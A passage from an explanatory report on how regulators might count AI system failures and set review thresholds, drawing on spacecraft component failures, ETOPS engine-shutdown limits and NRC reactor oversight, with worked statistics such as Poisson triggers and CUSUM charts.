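| 3 | Urgent letter labelled "routine" | None: the patient was already on a ward | By email | Unknown |
| 4 | Urgent letter labelled "routine" | The patient's diagnosis was delayed | On paper | Second page missing |
| 6 | Routine letter labelled "urgent" | It took an urgent appointment and delayed another patient's diagnosis | On paper | Unknown |
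| 8 | No label | None: a clerk found it the next morning | On paper | Second page missing |
| 9 | Urgent letter labelled "routine" | None: a clerk caught it | On paper | Unknown |

The size of the largest group depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the failures share | Weeks | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The system did not put the letter in the right queue | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 6 |
| Context | The letter arrived on paper | 1, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 5 |
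| Symptom | An urgent letter was labelled "routine" | 1, 3, 4, 9 | 4 |
| Apparent cause | The second page was missing | 1, 4, 8 | 3 |
| Harm | A diagnosis was delayed | 4, 6 | 2 |

If the hospital had promised to call in the developer after four failures of the same kind, it would do so under the first three rules but not the last two. The count also depends on how each rule's terms are defined. If the hospital defines the symptom as "wrong label", the failure in week six joins the group and the count rises to five. The developer might argue that failures have the same context only when they come from the same version of the system. The version changes weekly and the six failures happened in different weeks, so the largest group would then contain one failure.

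Three of the six failures have no apparent cause. A hospital that counts only by apparent cause would probably fix the scanner and close the case, although the letters in weeks three and nine were complete and the system still got them wrong. Counting by symptom gives the hospital a reason to keep investigating those two letters after it fixes the scanner. But counting by apparent cause connects the missing label in week eight with misfilings that look different. If the hospital counts only by harm, it focuses on weeks four and six, which may have nothing in common except bad luck.

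### Patterns that no single team can see

All of these rules work better with more records, but an organisation may have only one failure of its own. In 2007 a reaction wheel stopped working on TIMED, a NASA satellite. Reaction wheels are heavy spinning discs that turn a spacecraft. When a motor speeds up the wheel in one direction, the spacecraft rotates in the other. Spacecraft typically carry four wheels and can usually cope with losing one. TIMED had lost only one, so its own record contained no repeated failure.

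Scientific American's *The Wheels Come Off Kepler Planet-Finding Mission* describes earlier failures on other missions in virtually identical wheels, all made by Ithaco Space Systems. Wheels failed on FUSE, a NASA space telescope, in 2001, and on Hayabusa, a Japanese asteroid probe, in 2004 and 2005. Dawn, another NASA probe, lost two more in 2010 and 2012. Leitner lists all these missions together but dates the Hayabusa failures to 2005 and 2008, so even a pooled record needs checking.

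Problems with the wheels began to emerge in 2001, but NASA did not form a team to investigate them across its spacecraft until early 2007. John Troeltzsch, who managed the Kepler space telescope programme at the company that built it, told Scientific American that his team first realised how serious the problem was at the end of 2007, after the failure on TIMED.

By then Kepler was ready for launch, and its managers thought that new wheels or extra spares would cost too much and take years. They sent the four wheels back to Ithaco. The ball bearings already showed signs of pitting, and Ithaco replaced them. The engineers judged that the changes would prevent more failures. Kepler launched in March 2009, lost one wheel in July 2012 and another in May 2013, and could not continue its original search for planets. Pooling the failures had been enough to identify a bad component, but no one understood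 the cause well enough to correct it.

Researchers later proposed that solar storms caused the wheel failures. Hackaday's *Do Space Probes Fail Because of Space Weather* (2018) explains that the storms can create a voltage across a wheel's metal bearings. Small electric arcs then pit the metal, which increases friction until the motor can no longer turn the wheel. The researchers found that wheel failures on FUSE and Kepler correlated with storms, and their tests showed that arcs form easily. It is a good hypothesis, and nobody could have found that correlation from a single broken wheel. But engineers will probably never be able to inspect the failed wheels. Ithaco has since switched to ceramic bearings, and Hackaday considers the problem solved, though it gives no flight record for the new wheels.

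DORA would not have linked these failures, because each firm looks for recurring incidents only among its own. If forty hospitals use the referral system and each finds one misfiled letter, no hospital sees a repeated failure. Only the developer, or a regulator that collects reports of harmless failures from all forty hospitals, can see that it happened forty times.

### False patterns and missed ones

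The more features an investigator checks, the more coincidental matches there are to find. Suppose the hospital records 20 yes-or-no features for every letter, such as whether it came from a practice in the city or whether the patient is over 50. Each feature applies to half of all letters, and the features are unrelated to the errors and to each other. The chance that four misfiled letters all have or all lack a given feature is one in eight, but the chance that they match on at least one of the 20 is about 93 per cent. An investigator who searches the features for something the four letters have in common will therefore very likely find it, even though it has nothing to do with the errors. To avoid being misled, the hospital can choose the feature before it looks, or test any match on new letters, as it would with the scanner setting.

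A group can also cover too much equipment. In Popular Science's *Two NASA spacecraft died in one week*, an engineer on the Dawn mission said that other wheels from the same contractor had worked "just fine". A rule against using anything the contractor made would have excluded those wheels along with the bad ones.

Grouping failures too narrowly can hide a pattern. Leitner describes how engineers missed one in ceramic capacitors, small components that store electric charge. In 2007, while testing an instrument for NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, they found a leaky capacitor with a split between its internal layers. They replaced it but left the others from the same batch in place. In May 2014, a capacitor on the same board failed in orbit. Staff classified this as a random failure, so they did not carry out a wider review.

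An instrument on NASA's Landsat 8 satellite was drawing more and more current, and a long investigation could not confirm why. Engineers eventually traced the problem to capacitors and found similar splits in about half of the unused spares from that batch. A parts engineer only then remembered a conversation about a failed capacitor on the Solar Dynamics Observatory, and records showed that this capacitor came from another of the suspect batches. The same manufacturing problem caused failures or serious anomalies on six spacecraft, and two commercial ones were lost in 2018. People had also found the fault on at least one classified mission years earlier, but NASA never received the proper warnings.

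Calling the failures "random" was harmful here because it implied that there was nothing to compare. Grouping them by component and batch would have connected them without anyone needing to know the cause. Sharing a batch did not guarantee failure, though. A second board on the Solar Dynamics Observatory had capacitors from the same batch, soldered by another organisation, and had no trouble.

The two errors have different consequences, so the hospital can group failures differently for different decisions. If it asks the developer to look for a common cause that doesn't exist, it wastes some engineers' time. For that purpose, the group can include every wrong or missing label at every hospital that uses the system. If it switches the system off because of a coincidence, patients may wait longer while staff sort the letters by hand, so it should require a narrower group or better evidence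 first. When a test shows that the missing pages caused some of the failures, the hospital can group those separately and keep counting the rest.

Existing AI incident databases could in principle support this. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm, and that a database can use several at once. One scheme marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", so a later investigator can tell an established cause from an apparent one. The AI Incident Database hosts several such schemes but has not applied any of them to all its cases.

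Sidhu and colleagues also say it is an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes in many places. For the forty hospitals, the answer depends on why someone is counting. An engineer looking for the cause may have one fault to find, but a regulator who wants to know how many patients the fault put at risk has to count forty letters.

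## How many failures should trigger a review

A count of failures means little without the *exposure*, which is the amount of use the count covers, such as the number of tasks, hours or miles. Forty misfiled letters across the forty hospitals would be alarming out of 4,000 sorted, but a very good result out of four million.

The exposure should include only occasions when the failure could have happened. Suppose the first hospital's system sorted 3,600 letters in its nine weeks, and 400 of them were urgent. The system could make this error only on urgent letters, so its error rate was 1 per cent (four in 400), not 0.1 per cent (four in 3,600).

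Whether that is too high depends on what the hospital had reason to expect. If the developer promised to label 98 per cent of urgent letters correctly, the hospital should have expected eight misfilings, twice as many as it got. If the developer promised 99.8 per cent, it should have expected 0.8, and a system that accurate would have less than a 1 per cent chance of misfiling four or more.

A *trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires a stated increase in oversight. Here the increase is a review, in which someone looks at all the failures together and asks whether something has changed. The number of failures that triggers a review is fixed in advance because people who choose it after seeing the failures can avoid a review by setting it just above the count, or force one by setting it just below.

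### From an expected number to a trigger

When failures occur independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly *x* failures is

P(*x*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*x* / *x*!

where e is about 2.718 and *x*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *x*. The expected number is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks and performs 2,000 tasks a month has a λ of 2.

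For that system, the formula gives a 13.5 per cent chance of no failures in a month, 27.1 per cent each for one and two, 18.0 per cent for three, 9.0 per cent for four and 3.6 per cent for five. These total 98.3 per cent, leaving 1.7 per cent for six or more. The next table shows the same calculation for other triggers, and for a system whose true rate has doubled.

| Trigger: failures in one month | Chance if the rate is still 2 (false alarm) | Chance if the rate is now 4 (detection) |
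|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 11% |

A regulator that watches 100 such systems and reviews any with six or more failures in a month will get one or two false alarms a month, which is probably a tolerable workload. But if a system's failure rate doubles, this trigger has only a 21 per cent chance of catching it each month, so the regulator will take nearly five months on average to catch it. A lower trigger shortens the wait but produces more false alarms.

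More exposure makes false alarms rarer and real increases easier to detect. If ten hospitals of the same size pool their failures, they expect 20 a month in total, and a trigger of 31 gives a false alarm slightly less often than a trigger of six does for one hospital. If the true rate doubles, the pooled count reaches 31 in more than 90 per cent of months.

The trigger has to change with the workload. If the system takes on 50 per cent more tasks, λ rises to 3, and six or more failures occur in 8 per cent of months even though the system is no worse.

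The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a handbook on improving equipment reliability, defines a Poisson process as one in which counts from separate periods are independent and events practically never occur at the same instant. AI failures can easily break both conditions, for example when a clerk resubmits the same letter or a bad update affects everyone at once. If failures always came in pairs, with one pair expected a month, six or more failures would occur in 8 per cent of months instead of 1.7 per cent. The hospital can count resubmissions of a letter as one failure. It should be slower to merge failures that merely arrive together, because they may share a cause that reviewers ought to find.

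### Adding up evidence over several months

A monthly trigger ignores failures from earlier months. Suppose the counts over five months are 4, 5, 3, 5 and 4. No month reaches six, but the total is 21 when the regulator expected ten. A total that high would occur by chance only about once in 600 such periods.

Sequential methods keep a running total of the evidence. The *sequential probability ratio test* compares two hypotheses, that the rate is still 2 and that it has risen to 4. Each month's score is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that month's failure count if the rate is 4 divided by its probability if the rate is 2. Under the Poisson formula, a month with *x* failures scores 0.693*x* − 2, so three or more failures are evidence for the higher rate and two or fewer are evidence against it. The regulator adds up the monthly scores and stops when the total reaches 2.94 (the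 rate has doubled) or −2.94 (it has not). Those limits keep the chance of either mistake at roughly 5 per cent. For the five months above, the total runs 0.77, 2.24, 2.32 and 3.78, so it passes the upper limit and the test ends in the fourth month.

This test suits a question that needs an answer once, such as whether a correction has worked. For a system that runs indefinitely, a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is a better fit. Its rule is

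S(*t*) = the larger of 0 and S(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*, with a review when S(*t*) reaches *h*

Here *x*(*t*) is the number of failures in month *t*, *k* is an allowance that the regulator subtracts every month, and *h* is the limit. The best allowance for detecting a rise from 2 to 4 failures a month is the count that favors neither rate, (4 − 2) / ln(4/2) = 2.9, which rounds to 3. Because the sum never falls below zero, a system can't build up credit in good months to offset later failures. With a limit of 6, the sums for the same five months are 1, 3, 3, 5 and 6, so the regulator starts a review in the fifth month.

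Calculating the average wait for an alarm allows a fair comparison.

| True failures per month | 6 or more in one month | 7 or more in one month | CUSUM chart (*k* = 3, *h* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no change) | 60 months | 221 months | about 410 months |
| 3 | 11.9 months | 29.8 months | 19.5 months |
| 4 | 4.7 months | 9.0 months | 6.2 months |

The chart gives about half as many false alarms as the trigger of seven and takes about two-thirds as long to detect either increase. The trigger of six is even faster but gives nearly seven times as many false alarms as the chart. A regulator could sensibly use the chart to detect gradual deterioration and a high monthly trigger to detect sudden jumps.

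### Why unexplained failures deserve more weight

So far every failure has counted the same. But a review is about what the system will do next, and a failure that someone has explained and corrected is less likely to happen again, so it should count for less.

Suppose a system fails ten times in 100,000 tasks. Engineers explain six of the failures and make a correction that is 90 per cent effective, and they cannot explain the other four. If the system performs another 100,000 tasks, they should expect

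6 × (1 − 0.9) + 4 × (1 − 0) = 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 failures

The four unexplained failures were 40 per cent of the recorded failures but account for 87 per cent of the expected future failure rate, because each adds as much to that rate as ten corrected failures.

Engineers use the same arithmetic in reliability-growth models, which estimate how much a product will improve once its known faults are corrected. The Department of Defense handbook calls the 0.9 a *fix effectiveness factor*, the fraction by which a correction reduces the rate of one kind of failure. It calls the kinds of failure that engineers will correct B-modes and the rest A-modes. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* explains that in Crow's extended model, a widely used version, the rate of the A-modes stays the same. An unexplained failure is in effect an A-mode, because nobody knows what to correct. An explained failure that the developer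 decides not to correct is also an A-mode and should get the same weight.

The calculation holds only if future tasks resemble past ones, the different kinds of failure occur independently, and the observed counts are close to the true rates. The last condition is doubtful with numbers this small, because four failures in 100,000 tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one and ten per 100,000.

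The effectiveness figure may be little more than a guess. Snyder, Fregeau and Spalding (2014), in *Discrete Reliability Projection*, note that it usually comes from engineering judgement. If the correction in the example is only 50 per cent effective, the expected number rises from 4.6 to 7. A developer that wants its failures to count for less has a reason to overestimate the figure, so a regulator should treat it as zero until the developer has tested the correction. If an error occurs in 2 per cent of runs, a test of 1,500 runs should produce about 30 errors without the correction and about three with one that is 90 per cent effective.

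The calculation also assumes that corrections introduce no new defects. According to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), growth models are of limited use for predicting software reliability, mainly because correcting one defect sometimes introduces another. This is a serious objection to using the 4.6 as a forecast for an AI system, because retraining can cause unintended changes in behaviour. It is a weaker objection to the weighting, because new defects add to the total without making the unexplained failures less likely to recur.

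Finally, 4.6 excludes kinds of failure that have not appeared yet. Snyder and colleagues analyse a missile that failed in 11 of 27 firings, for seven different reasons. Corrections that engineers rated as 70 to 95 per cent effective raise its projected reliability from 59 to 82 per cent, assuming that it has 50 possible kinds of failure. If the seven known kinds were the only ones left, its reliability would be about 97 per cent, so most of the remaining risk comes from the 43 that nobody has seen.

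A regulator can apply the weighting without such a model by keeping a second count, of unexplained failures only, with a lower trigger. The regulator removes a failure from this count when its explanation passes a test, and adds it back if the failure recurs after the correction.

### Engine shutdowns over the ocean

Aviation regulators have published rate thresholds for engine shutdowns in flight, which are rare, easy to count and potentially fatal. When one engine of a twin-engine airliner stops, the crew flies to the nearest suitable airport on the other engine, which may take hours on an ocean route. The US rules for such flights, known as ETOPS, limit how often engines may shut down before the airline has to carry out a review. The current limits, as reproduced in the eCFR (the official online edition of US federal rules), get stricter as the permitted flight to the airport gets longer.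 The last two columns are simple arithmetic, using four hours as the example for the longest flights.

| Permitted flight on one engine | Limit per 1,000 engine hours | One shutdown in | Chance that the other engine also stops on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | 0.05 | 20,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 3 hours | 0.03 | 33,000 hours | 1 in 11,000 |
| More than 3 hours | 0.02 | 50,000 hours | 1 in 12,500 |

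(Parts of the North Pacific have a slightly different boundary.) The limits fall at about the rate needed to keep the danger constant. But the figures in the last column are right only if the two engines fail independently, and they may not if, say, one mechanic made the same mistake on both. An airline whose average over the past 12 months exceeds its limit must therefore look for common causes and systemic errors across its operations, and report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 30 days.

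Shutdown rates vary more by chance in small fleets. An airline with five twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulates 40,000 engine hours. A single shutdown that year puts its rate at 0.025 per 1,000 engine hours, above the strictest limit of 0.02. An airline with 100 such aircraft would need 17 shutdowns in a year to exceed that limit. If the true rate for both is 0.01, the chance of exceeding the limit in a given year is 33 per cent for the small airline and about 0.4 per cent for the large one.

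The FAA's guidance on the rules, *AC 120-42B* (2008), allows for this problem. A small airline that exceeds the limit must still investigate, but the FAA considers whether the rate is high only because the fleet has flown so few hours. The agency also states that it will not withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate, and that the airline may not find the root cause within its 30 days.

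The rules also pool engine hours and shutdowns across airlines. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, one route to approval requires a combination of aircraft and engine to have accumulated at least 250,000 engine hours worldwide, although the FAA can accept fewer. At the 0.05 limit, that many hours would produce 12 or 13 shutdowns, enough to make the rate meaningful. A separate regulation also applies limits to the world fleet after approval, as quoted in training material from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations. Pooling can therefore reveal a fault in the engine's design even if no airline has had more than one shutdown.

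### Unplanned reactor shutdowns

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts *scrams*, which are rapid shutdowns of a reactor. Its indicator covers unplanned scrams over the past four quarters, whether a person or an automatic system started them:

scrams × 7,000 / hours for which the reactor was running

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) sets thresholds at more than 3, more than 6 and more than 25 unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year for a reactor that runs 80 per cent of the time. Crossing each threshold leads to closer oversight.

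The NRC placed the Callaway plant in Missouri under closer oversight after three scrams in 2020, combined with unusually few running hours, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. The low running hours made the difference, because three scrams exceed the first threshold only if the reactor has run for less than 7,000 hours. In a full year of 8,760 hours, three scrams give a rate of 2.4 per 7,000 hours, which is below the threshold.

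With very few hours, one scram would be enough to cross the threshold. *RIS 00-021* (2000) explains that the NRC therefore decided not to calculate a value below 2,400 hours for a version of the indicator it tested that year. Plants still had to report the underlying figures.

The NRC set the first threshold by looking at each plant's worst recorded value and choosing a number that about 95 per cent of plants had stayed below. It rejected the common method of adding two standard deviations to the average, because a few very bad plants could have pushed the threshold up. For the two higher thresholds, it used risk models to estimate how many scrams would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by 1 in 100,000 and by 1 in 10,000.

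An AI regulator could copy the first method as soon as it had comparable records from enough users. The second method needs a model that connects a rise in minor failures to the chance of a disaster, and no such model exists for most AI systems.

Thresholds based on past performance also go out of date. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that US reactors have had roughly half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the programme's first five years. Suppose a plant's expected rate has fallen from one scram per 7,000 hours to half that. If the rate then doubles, it returns to its old level, and the plant has only a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the first threshold in a year. The threshold now mostly catches plants that have become much worse. NRC staff planned to begin reviewing the indicators individually in January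 2026.

### When one failure is enough

A trigger of six means accepting five failures before anyone reviews them. That is reasonable for a letter that spends an extra day in the wrong queue, but not for a death. Statistics point the same way, because an event that should almost never happen is strong evidence when it happens once. The hospital could use triggers like these:

| What the failure could have caused | Expected number | Trigger | Chance of a false alarm |
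|---|---|---|---|
| A delay of a few days | 2 a month | 6 in a month | 1.7% a month |
| A diagnosis delayed by weeks | 1 a year | 4 in a year | 1.9% a year |
| Death or permanent injury | 1 in 100 years | 1 | 1% a year |

As in JPL's ratings, the first column refers to what the failure could have caused if nobody had caught it.

A long period without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a system has performed 100,000 tasks with no catastrophic failure, its true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in a million, the operator would need about three million tasks with no catastrophic failure.

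Aviation and nuclear regulators both apply this principle. An airline must report every unplanned engine shutdown on its ETOPS aircraft within 96 hours and investigate the cause, even if its shutdown rate is low. The FAA says a single event may call for corrective action even when the rate is within the limit. If the rate exceeds the limit, the airline must also search more widely for a common cause.

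The NRC has a second indicator, which counts scrams with complications, such as a loss of the normal water supply to the reactor or its steam generators. Two such scrams in four quarters exceed its threshold. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argues on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a nuclear industry association, that the NRC should drop this indicator because the main one already includes these scrams and NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram anyway. The indicator has also caused confusion, accounting for four of the eight requests for clarification that the NRC had received since 2022.

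The argument is somewhat persuasive if inspectors examine each event thoroughly. But an inspector who follows up one scram may not connect it with another nine months earlier, and the main indicator counts complicated and routine scrams equally.

### Missing reports

All these calculations assume that people notice failures and report them. Engine shutdowns and scrams are hard to miss, and King describes the scram data as objective, but a misfiled letter may go unnoticed for weeks or forever.

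Suppose staff report half of all failures. If the true rate is 4 a month, the regulator sees an average of 2, and a trigger of six goes off in 1.7 per cent of months instead of 21 per cent. The regulator can correct for this if the reported share is stable and it also bases the expected number on reports. It would then expect one report a month and could set the trigger at four, which would give a false alarm in 1.9 per cent of months. If the true rate doubled from 2 to 4, this trigger would go off in 14 per cent of months, so it would still be useful, though weaker than a trigger based on full reporting.

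Changes in reporting are more damaging. If the hospital trains its clerks to spot errors and they go from reporting half of them to reporting all of them, the count doubles even though the system is no worse. A trigger that penalised the hospital for this would discourage it from looking for errors. If staff get tired of filling in forms, the count falls and the system seems to improve.

To measure failures without relying on reports, the hospital could have a doctor reread a random sample of the letters that the system labelled "routine" each month. The sample would show how many errors the clerks are missing, and its exposure (the number of letters checked) would be known. The NRC's *PI Summary* similarly mentions regular inspections to verify the figures that plants submit each quarter.

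### Gaming a published threshold

Once a developer knows that six failures lead to a review, it has a reason to keep the count below six. It can give the sixth failure a different label, or split one group of failures into two. It can also give the system thousands of easy tasks, which lowers the failure rate without preventing any failures.

Soon after the NRC introduced its indicator, the nuclear industry warned that counting manual shutdowns against a plant might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they think something is going wrong. In response, the NRC tested an alternative indicator at volunteer plants for six months. It kept the original because it concluded that the alternative would probably miss some scrams and that fixing this would make the indicator more complicated. AI systems present the same problem wherever a person can intervene. If the hospital counts every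 time a clerk overrules the system, clerks may come under pressure to overrule it less often.

Precise definitions prevent some of this. The ETOPS rule requires an airline to include all engines of the same type across its ETOPS fleet, so it can't leave out its worst aircraft. For an AI system, the regulator could set the grouping rule and define which kinds of task count as exposure before it starts counting. It could also count the error that made a clerk intervene, rather than the intervention itself, and use the random sample to find errors that nobody corrected.

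A company has less to gain from hiding its sixth failure if the consequence is a review rather than an automatic ban, which is a good argument for the FAA's policy on high rates. The FAA can also act on a single event, so staying under the limit doesn't guarantee that an airline will avoid action.

It seems better for a regulator to publish its threshold and keep secret which letters the doctor will reread. If the threshold were secret, the hospital could not tell whether the regulator was treating it like other hospitals, and outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had ignored its own trigger. The NRC adopted its indicators in 2000 partly because people had criticised its previous system as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency.

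## How nuclear and chemical regulators step up oversight

*Graded oversight* is a fixed series of levels of scrutiny and restriction, each with conditions for entering and leaving it. It lets a regulator decide in advance how much oversight to add when failures reach a set number, and when to remove it. The NRC has taken this approach since 2000, using a table called the Action Matrix to determine how closely it watches each US nuclear power plant. The current version is in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, an NRC manual chapter issued on 14 May 2026.

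### What the colours mean

The NRC puts two kinds of evidence into the matrix. Operators submit performance indicators every quarter, such as the rate of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors write up findings when an operator falls short. Each indicator or finding gets a colour for its importance to safety, from Green (very low) through White (low) and Yellow (moderate) to Red (high). It also belongs to one of seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. One covers events that could start an accident, and another covers the systems that would limit its effects.

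In the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2023), an earlier edition of the chapter, White meant "low-to-moderate" and Yellow meant "substantial". The colours are therefore a more reliable basis than the words for comparing old and new records.

A finding's colour measures its risk, so a finding can be White whether or not anyone knows why the problem occurred. The cause matters when one problem produces both a finding and a bad indicator. The NRC then counts the problem only once, using whichever leads to closer oversight if it has a choice.

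### The five columns

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the operator must analyse | Extra NRC inspection | Who meets the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the operator identified itself | The causes of any such White findings | None beyond the normal programme | Nobody, beyond routine contact |
| **2** | Any other White inputs | The cause of each, plus any common causes if several are in one cornerstone | A review of the operator's analysis | An NRC branch chief or division director |
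| **3** | One Yellow input | Its causes, including any weakness in safety culture | A broader review, plus an independent check of how far the problem extends | The head of the NRC's regional office, in public |
| **4** | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | The causes of each problem and of all of them together, plus an outside assessment of safety culture | The broadest review, including the NRC's own assessment of safety culture | The NRC's executive director, in public, and the commissioners, normally within six months |
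| **5** | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will run the plant safely | Safety culture, through an outside assessment | Inspections under a separate process for plants that are shut down | The executive director and the commissioners |

Safety culture includes whether staff feel free to report problems and whether managers act on the reports. Meetings about security problems are closed to the public.

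In Columns 2 and 3 the operator investigates and the NRC checks its work. In Column 4 the NRC must also issue a *confirmatory action letter*, which records what the operator has promised to do. It can go further and demand information or issue an order, which can include shutting down the plant. Under the manual, staff must consider these steps when significant new information arrives, but they don't have to take them. Staff can also inspect a few important areas before the operator has finished its analysis, to judge whether the plant should keep running.

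The NRC puts a plant in Column 5 when it judges the operator's performance unacceptable, rather than by counting colours, and then orders the plant to shut down. The manual's examples of unacceptable performance include several serious violations, a loss of confidence that the operator can keep the plant within its design limits, and a pattern of management failing to stop significant problems from recurring. Plants normally pass through Column 4 first, but they don't have to. So the NRC uses fixed rules for extra inspections, which take up an operator's time and money, and relies on judgement to decide whether to shut a plant down.

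### How a plant gets out

A finding counts until the operator satisfies all the objectives of the extra inspection. If the inspectors are not satisfied, they schedule another visit. Until 2023, findings had to count for four quarters. An operator can now clear a finding sooner, but it may count for much longer if the operator can't explain the problem to the inspectors' satisfaction.

Indicators need an additional rule because they improve on their own as old events drop out of the calculation. If a plant's shutdown indicator turns White in the spring and returns to Green in the summer, before the inspection, the NRC opens a substitute White finding, and the plant stays in Column 2 until it passes the inspection.

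This precaution makes sense for AI systems too. If the hospital's system keeps misfiling an average of about four letters every nine weeks, it still has a 17 per cent chance of going four weeks without an error, so one such month would be a poor reason to cancel the clerk's second reading.

The NRC also prevents operators from benefiting when its own decisions are slow. In one of the manual's examples, a plant is in Column 3 with a Yellow finding, which it clears in the middle of the first quarter. In March, inspectors identify a new problem, but the NRC doesn't rate it Yellow until late June. The second finding counts from 1 January, the start of the quarter in which inspectors identified the problem. Both findings were therefore open in the first quarter, so the plant moves to Column 4 even though it corrected the first problem months earlier.

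Column 4 is the hardest to leave. A plant stays there until the NRC has verified the commitments in the confirmatory action letter, even if the plant has no open findings. According to the manual, this is because real improvements typically take longer than several quarters. For up to two years after the plant leaves Column 4, the NRC can keep some of the extra oversight, including up to 200 hours of additional inspection.

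These exit rules depend on what the NRC accepts as an explanation. In 2019 it replaced references to "root cause" analyses of significant findings with the broader term "causal" analyses. An operator could therefore leave a column without identifying the root cause, if inspectors find its explanation adequate.

### Several White findings no longer add up

Until this year, three White inputs open at once could put a plant in Column 3. The NRC's 2023 text required them to be in the same cornerstone or the same broader group of cornerstones. Now a plant with three or even six White inputs stays in Column 2. White findings that the operator identified itself no longer count, although the NRC still checks the corrections in a smaller, routine inspection.

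The new edition also removes a route into Column 4. Previously, a plant moved there if it had a Yellow input open for more than five quarters and also had a White input. Column 4 is still officially called the "Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone Column", but a plant can enter it without having a repetitive problem. A plant that stays in Column 3 for three years faces, at most, a possible invitation to meet the commissioners.

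Gavrilas (2025) made the case for the change in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, a paper she submitted to the commissioners as the NRC's executive director. She argued that each White finding should lead to its own proportionate response, as Green findings do, because a White finding represents a specific, fairly low level of risk. The Column 2 inspection already expands when there are several White findings, and inspectors spared the larger Column 3 inspection can work on other things. No plant had entered Column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015. A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order also required the NRC to make oversight more efficient.

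Gavrilas also listed drawbacks. A plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 too long, and nobody would independently check whether its safety culture had contributed to those problems. If that happened, the NRC could make an exception and add oversight.

Three of the five commissioners supported the change:

- Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, wrote that the oversight process "was not designed to be a predictive program". He trusted the NRC's inspectors at each plant to notice a decline.
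- Wright (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, approved it without discussing accumulation specifically.
- Weaver approved the whole paper, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026).
- Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, voted against. In his view, the absence of cases since 2015 could mean that the old rule was working.
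- Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, considered the decision premature. If White findings that operators identified themselves no longer counted, three of the remaining kind might be a good sign of trouble.

The decision, recorded by Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, is dated 26 January 2026.

### Do small failures add up?

The absence of cases since 2015 is weak evidence for either side, because the NRC changed the definition at the end of that year and made Column 3 harder to trigger. Before then, two White inputs in one cornerstone were enough.

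White findings are rare, which is a better reason to count them together. Gavrilas reports only 84 findings above Green in the ten years to 2024. The United States has roughly 55 nuclear power sites, so that is about 0.15 per site per year. If each finding stayed open for a year and they occurred independently, the chance that a given site had three or more open at once would be about 1 in 1,900, and the chance that any site in the country did would be about 3 per cent. A plant with three is therefore very unlikely to have them by chance alone. It probably has a higher underlying rate of problems, or one cause behind several of them.

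Treating White findings like Green ones ignores the evidence they provide about the organisation that produced them. Three White findings provide that evidence even though their modest risks may add up to a modest total, as Gavrilas's argument implies.

The same paper contains evidence that even Green findings are informative when there are many of them. Inspectors label many findings with an underlying weakness, such as poor human performance or poor handling of known problems. When a plant collects enough findings with the same label within a year, the NRC records a "theme". One NRC review found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year. They were also nearly twice as likely to have a precursor, an event that could have led to serious reactor damage if more had gone wrong.

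Stricter inspectors could partly explain the first result, since they would record more small findings and more serious ones. They are less likely to explain the precursors, because the NRC identifies those through a separate programme. Gavrilas used the evidence to argue for keeping the themes. If a collection of Green findings can warn of decline, a collection of White ones probably should too.

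Themes have also become harder to reach. A theme used to require six findings that shared one of 23 specific labels. Only three broad labels remain, and a theme now requires 20 findings for human performance or 12 for the handling of problems, though a single finding can be enough if staff are afraid to raise concerns. Gavrilas applied the original threshold of four findings to the records since 2015 and found that it would have produced 89 themes. Half of them would have lasted only one assessment period, which supports her view that operators often correct such weaknesses without the NRC's help.

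Inspectors will probably record fewer findings. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports a staff proposal that could cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC (2026) announced in March that it had approved a leaner programme. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), new screening criteria will also mean fewer documented findings of very low significance. If findings fell by 38 per cent, a plant that now has 20 in a year would have about 12 and would no longer reach the threshold, without being any safer. The commissioners have told staff to re-evaluate the thresholds.

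Marzano's objection seems right because a threshold depends on what inspectors look for, what they write down and how long each item counts. Changing all of these at once makes it hard to know what the threshold still detects.

A rule based on accumulation could respond to several minor failures by requiring a search for a common cause, rather than an immediate move to a higher level of restriction. The NRC kept a version of this in Column 2, where an operator with several White inputs in one cornerstone must analyse them together. Three White inputs in three different cornerstones do not require a joint analysis, although a single weakness, such as poor maintenance, could have caused them all.

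### Pilgrim

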